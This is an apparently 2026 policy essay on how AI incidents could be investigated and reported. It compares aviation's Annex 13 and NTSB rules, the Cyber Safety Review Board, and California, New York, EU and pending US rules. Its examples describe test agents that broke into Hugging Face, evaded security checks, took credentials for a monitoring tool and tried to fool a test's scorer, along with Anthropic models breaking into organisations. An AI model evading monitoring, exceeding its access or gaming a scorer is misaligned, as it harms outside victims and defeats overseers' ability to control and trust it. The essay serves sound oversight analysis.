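Most countries follow an international rule for air accidents, Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) maintains. ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* describes prevention as the "sole objective" of an investigation, which does not apportion blame or liability. Courts and regulators can still do so, but ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) states that their proceedings must be separate from the investigation.

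The NTSB applies the same principle at its hearings, where it says it does not permit questions about fault or liability. AVweb's *NTSB Accident Investigations* notes that FAA inspectors who investigate on the NTSB's behalf are not supposed to use what they learn to penalise anybody. The U.S. Code also bars anyone from using the board's report in a lawsuit for damages arising from the accident.

This last protection covers only the report in which the board determines the probable cause. Investigators also write factual reports, and eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions* confirms that no statute stops a court from admitting them. A family can therefore show a jury what the investigators found in the wreckage, but has to prove the cause with its own experts.

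The two can be hard to separate. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which a federal court in Washington State excluded a board report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it. An AI law with the same rule would need to specify which documents count as facts. For example, a count of transcripts containing falsified tool calls depends partly on a model's judgement about what qualifies as falsification.

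Annex 13 also sets a timetable. IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the airlines' trade association, says investigators should publish a preliminary report within 30 days of an accident that attracts wide attention. The final report should follow within 12 months if possible. Otherwise, the investigating country must publish an update on each anniversary of the accident.

For a break-in on 11 July, a preliminary report would have been due on 10 August. METR's draft of 7 August probably covered only a minority of the agents' activity, so the report could have given the main dates and models but little about how the agents had organised themselves. Under Annex 13, a preliminary report need only give established facts and an account of progress, which suits the evidence available after a month.

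The investigating country sends a draft of the final report to the other countries involved, which usually have 30 days to comment. Investigators should attach any comments they do not accept. A developer that disagreed with a finding could use the same procedure, and readers would see its objection next to the finding.

Deciding which country investigates would be harder. Annex 13 gives the task to the country where the accident happened, and lets the operator's country and the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built take part. But an AI agent running on servers in one country can break into a company in another through machines in a third. The simplest rule would be for the developer's country to lead, since it can compel the developer to hand over transcripts. Investigators from the victims' countries would have a guaranteed place. But a government that sees its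 AI companies as a national asset might not investigate them thoroughly, so other countries would need a right to proceed if it did nothing. Annex 13 gives them a similar right when the responsible country fails to answer a request within 30 days.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board, the closest software equivalent to the NTSB, lasted in its original form for just under three years. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021 after a series of serious hacks, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022. Its 15 members came from government and private companies and served alongside their ordinary jobs. A department official chaired the board, with a Google security executive as deputy.

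The board completed three reviews. They covered a flaw in the widely used free software Log4j, the loosely organised hacking group Lapsus$, and a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service by hackers linked to China.

The Microsoft review shows that persistent outside investigators can get a company to correct its public account. In September 2023, Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers had probably obtained a digital key that let them into its customers' email. Microsoft told the board in November that the explanation was inaccurate, but corrected it publicly only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. The board's report called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

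But Microsoft had chosen to cooperate. The board could not issue subpoenas, so a company could have refused to answer it, just as OpenAI could have refused METR. In 2023 the department asked Congress to give the board limited subpoena power, but Congress did not pass such a law.

The board also had conflicts of interest. Some members worked for companies that competed with those under review, and the government had a stake in what the board investigated. Biden's order told the board to begin with the SolarWinds espionage campaign, in which hackers had entered Homeland Security's own systems, but the board reviewed Log4j instead and never examined SolarWinds.

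In January 2025, at the start of the second Trump administration, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. The department could end the board's work because an executive order had created the board, whereas only Congress can abolish the National Transportation Safety Board. A board for AI incidents would need a statute, and its members should probably be full-time staff who do not work for AI companies.

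### What developers have to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The act recognises four kinds of critical incident:

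- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The act sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to draw out this behaviour do not count.

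SB 53 covers internal models because it defines a powerful model by the computing power used in training, whether or not the developer releases it. The law's definition of an incident is a much bigger obstacle. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that agents evaded automated security checks at both companies. The agents also read 956 secrets stored at OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert. A regulator could argue that this was deception and that it increased the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI could reply that the agents were mostly trying to fool a test's scorer.

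Anthropic's incidents fit the definition even less well. Nobody was hurt, and the models mostly did not deceive Anthropic to get around its controls. A developer could probably have had all four incidents without being required to report any of them to California.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. The state amended it to follow California's law closely, so it has much the same gap.

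Under Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must document serious incidents and possible remedies, and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". Companies that sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice promise a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. They also promise to analyse the root cause and keep their documentation for at least five years.

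The EU scheme is the only one of these that requires an explanation, but it may not cover the models whose incidents most need explaining. The Next Web points out that the duties begin when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model that ran most of the agents. OpenAI might still have had to report this incident, because some of the agents ran on the commercial GPT-5.6 Sol. If every agent had run on the research model, the EU might have had no right to a report, even if the attack had been just as damaging.

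| Rules | Deadline | Internal test models | What the company must do besides giving notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Covered | No specific duty to find the cause or preserve the model |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours | Largely as in California | Largely as in California |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Without undue delay | Generally not covered before release | Document the incident and possible remedies |
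| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Generally as in the act | Analyse the root cause and keep documentation for five years |
| US air accident rules | Immediately | | Preserve wreckage and records for the NTSB |

Even the EU code does not clearly require a developer to keep a model in a state that investigators can rerun.

#### Why the trigger matters more than the deadline

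Whether OpenAI would have met these deadlines depends heavily on the definition of an incident. By its own dates, OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face and announced it the next day. Counting from 20 July, it would have met every deadline above except aviation's "immediately".

The alert of 27 June would probably not have been reportable under either state's law, because the activity behind it had hurt nobody and had stayed inside OpenAI. If it had been reportable, New York's 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, 11 days before the break-in, which could have given a regulator time to ask why the test was still running. The other state's 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, a day after the break-in.

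Deadlines that start at discovery also don't apply to incidents that nobody has noticed. Under California's rule, Anthropic's 15 days to report its January incident would have begun only in August. A developer that rarely searches its transcripts will have few deadlines to meet, so a reporting law should also require regular searches of transcripts from risky tests.

A report to a regulator may not reach the victim. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's reporting rule would have required Anthropic to warn the organisations its models had broken into. Data breach laws sometimes require a warning, but usually only if someone took personal data. A victim needs to replace stolen passwords within hours, so a developer should have to warn the victim before reporting to any regulator.

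### Subpoenas and pending bills

The Next Web reports that 15 US states responded to the July attack by telling OpenAI to preserve its documents, and that Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena a few weeks later. The preservation demand may prove more useful than the subpoena for investigating causes, because it gives OpenAI a reason to keep staff messages about the June alert that it might otherwise delete.

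An attorney general can subpoena material that METR's agreement excluded, including evidence of what staff knew and when. But an attorney general investigates whether a company broke the law, so the people who decided to let the test run on 27 June would probably answer through lawyers. An attorney general who found no violation would also have little reason to publish an explanation. Committees of Congress and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can also compel evidence, but neither has a permanent staff whose job is to work out why AI systems fail.

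Several members of Congress want national reporting rules. The broadest of their bills is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It would require independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill came two days after OpenAI's announcement but was not a response to it, since Obernolte and Trahan had published a draft of the wider package in June.

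*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It had not had a hearing as of 17 September, but Obernolte hoped for one in November and thought the package could reach a vote of the full House in December. For three years, the wider package would also override state laws on how developers build models, and Trahan's office said federal rules would replace the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Developers would then have one set of rules to follow, but if the federal definition of an incident were as narrow as California's, no state could require more.

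The bill relies on verifiers, organisations that the government would license to check developers' safety measures. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this approach, praises the bill for letting verifiers compete and letting the government revoke a verifier's licence if its work fails. Competition could improve verifiers' methods, but it could also make them lenient if developers choose and pay them, because a strict verifier would lose customers. Fathom also wants the government to have more power to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

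Like an audit, verification could also find nothing wrong and still leave an incident unexplained.

Republican Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act has a broader trigger. *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, an announcement in the Gladewater Mirror, says developers would have seven days to tell the Department of Commerce about dangerous activity, such as a model trying to evade human oversight, even if nobody had been hurt. For the most serious cases, the department would have to notify leaders in Congress within 48 hours. Developers could file an incomplete report and add to it later, which is sensible given how much both OpenAI and Anthropic had to revise.

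That bill would have required a report on the 27 June alert by 4 July, a week before the break-in, if the Commerce Department had designated the model and treated the agents' behaviour as evasion. Those are large assumptions, because the department would decide which models to cover.

Another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would create a framework for independent oversight and for shutting down dangerous models, according to the Indian Express. In the same report, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, complained that the company faced "no oversight, no requirements, no licensing". He overstated the case, because California's law already applied to OpenAI, but no US law assigned an independent body to investigate what had happened. None of the bills' sponsors has described a permanent investigator with the NTSB's powers.

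### Candour and accountability

The argument for protecting people from blame is that they will otherwise hide their mistakes. In the early years of American civil aviation, the Department of Commerce refused to release its accident reports, even to members of Congress. It had no subpoena power, so it depended on pilots who volunteered to talk, and it feared they would stop if their statements became public or appeared in injury lawsuits. Newspapers and the public objected that secrecy did nothing to build confidence in flying.

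Today's law partly resolves the conflict by setting separate rules for how investigators get evidence and what others can do with it. Witnesses have to cooperate, but nobody can use the board's conclusions to sue them. Investigators need both rules because subpoenaed witnesses who lack this protection give careful answers drafted by lawyers, and an investigator with no subpoena power has to rely on voluntary cooperation.

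The argument that legal protection encourages candour is weaker for some kinds of AI evidence. A pilot may be the only person who knows what happened in the cockpit, but a developer has a transcript of what its agent did, and its contents are the same whether or not a court might read it. Protection matters most for what staff know but did not write down. OpenAI's on-call staff, for example, are more likely to explain their decision of 27 June honestly if their answers cannot get them fired or sued.

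Victims have good reasons to object to protection from blame. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials because of an OpenAI test that it had not chosen to join. If protection stopped it from learning what happened or recovering its costs, it would be paying for what OpenAI learned about safety. Clem Delangue, its chief executive, wants the law to force companies to publish records of what engineers asked for and what agents did, according to The Next Web. Publishing everything would be a mistake, because the July transcripts contain attack methods and probably stolen credentials. The law could instead give victims a right to the records of what agents did to their own systems.

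No-blame investigations also do not guarantee that blame falls fairly. After the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable. They charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The NTSB criticized Uber's supervision, but this led to no criminal case. Similarly, after an AI incident, an on-call engineer could be punished for a decision that was likely because managers had left the rules unclear.

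#### Penalties that encourage hiding

A fine can make disclosure less likely if it punishes the wrong thing. Suppose that a developer discovers an incident that nobody else knows about. Disclosing it will cost the developer a certain amount in lawsuits, fines and lost business. If it stays silent, there is a probability *q* that the incident comes out anyway, and the developer then pays the same costs plus a penalty for hiding it. A company that cares only about money will disclose if:

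penalty for hiding > cost of disclosure × (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*

| Chance of being found out | Penalty needed if disclosure costs $10 million | Penalty needed if disclosure costs $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $40 million | $8 million |
| 50% | $10 million | $2 million |
| 90% | $1.1 million | $0.2 million |

California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation. If disclosure costs $10 million, a single fine of that size is enough to make disclosure the cheaper choice only when the chance of being found out is above about 91%. The $10 million is invented, and real companies also worry about their reputation and about employees who might speak up, but the formula shows what lawmakers can change. Fining a developer for the incident itself raises the cost of disclosure and so encourages silence, while fining it for concealment encourages disclosure. Regular searches and protection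 for whistleblowers raise *q*, which reduces the penalty needed.

Lawmakers could encourage disclosure by sparing companies that report promptly from regulatory fines. They should not cancel victims' claims for this purpose, because victims would then lose compensation so that developers would report. The exemption also should not cover a company that knew about a danger and ignored it, because a reckless company could then avoid a fine just by reporting promptly.

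#### Privilege and trade secrets

Hiring investigators through lawyers can make their findings harder for outsiders to obtain. OpenAI, for instance, retained CrowdStrike to assist its outside lawyers. American companies often arrange forensic work this way after a breach because courts may then treat the experts' reports as confidential legal work. That protection does not cover the facts themselves, and judges sometimes refuse to grant it. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit.

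A company can properly seek confidential legal advice, but it is a problem if its lawyers control the only thorough account of an incident. The NTSB avoids this by running its own investigation and keeping lawyers out of it. Companies that take part also promise the NTSB that they will not claim privilege in accident lawsuits over anything they received through the investigation, once the agency lifts its limits on sharing.

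Another option is to let companies share privileged material with the government without losing the privilege. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allowed this for information about cyber threats, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). It also kept companies' commercial information confidential. But in February 2026 Congress extended the act only until 30 September, and companies are unlikely to rely on a protection that keeps coming close to expiring. The act's protections would also suit the addresses and credentials used in an attack better than a model's reasoning or training data.

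The NTSB's rules on trade secrets are a better model than the contracts METR has signed. Companies mark what they consider confidential, but the board can still examine it. Under the U.S. Code, the board can publish a trade secret to protect health and safety, even if the company objects, as long as it first gives the company notice and a chance to comment.

For METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research, the company itself decided what to remove. A public board might well have agreed that some of the evidence was too dangerous to publish, but readers would have known that people with no financial stake in the company had made the decision.
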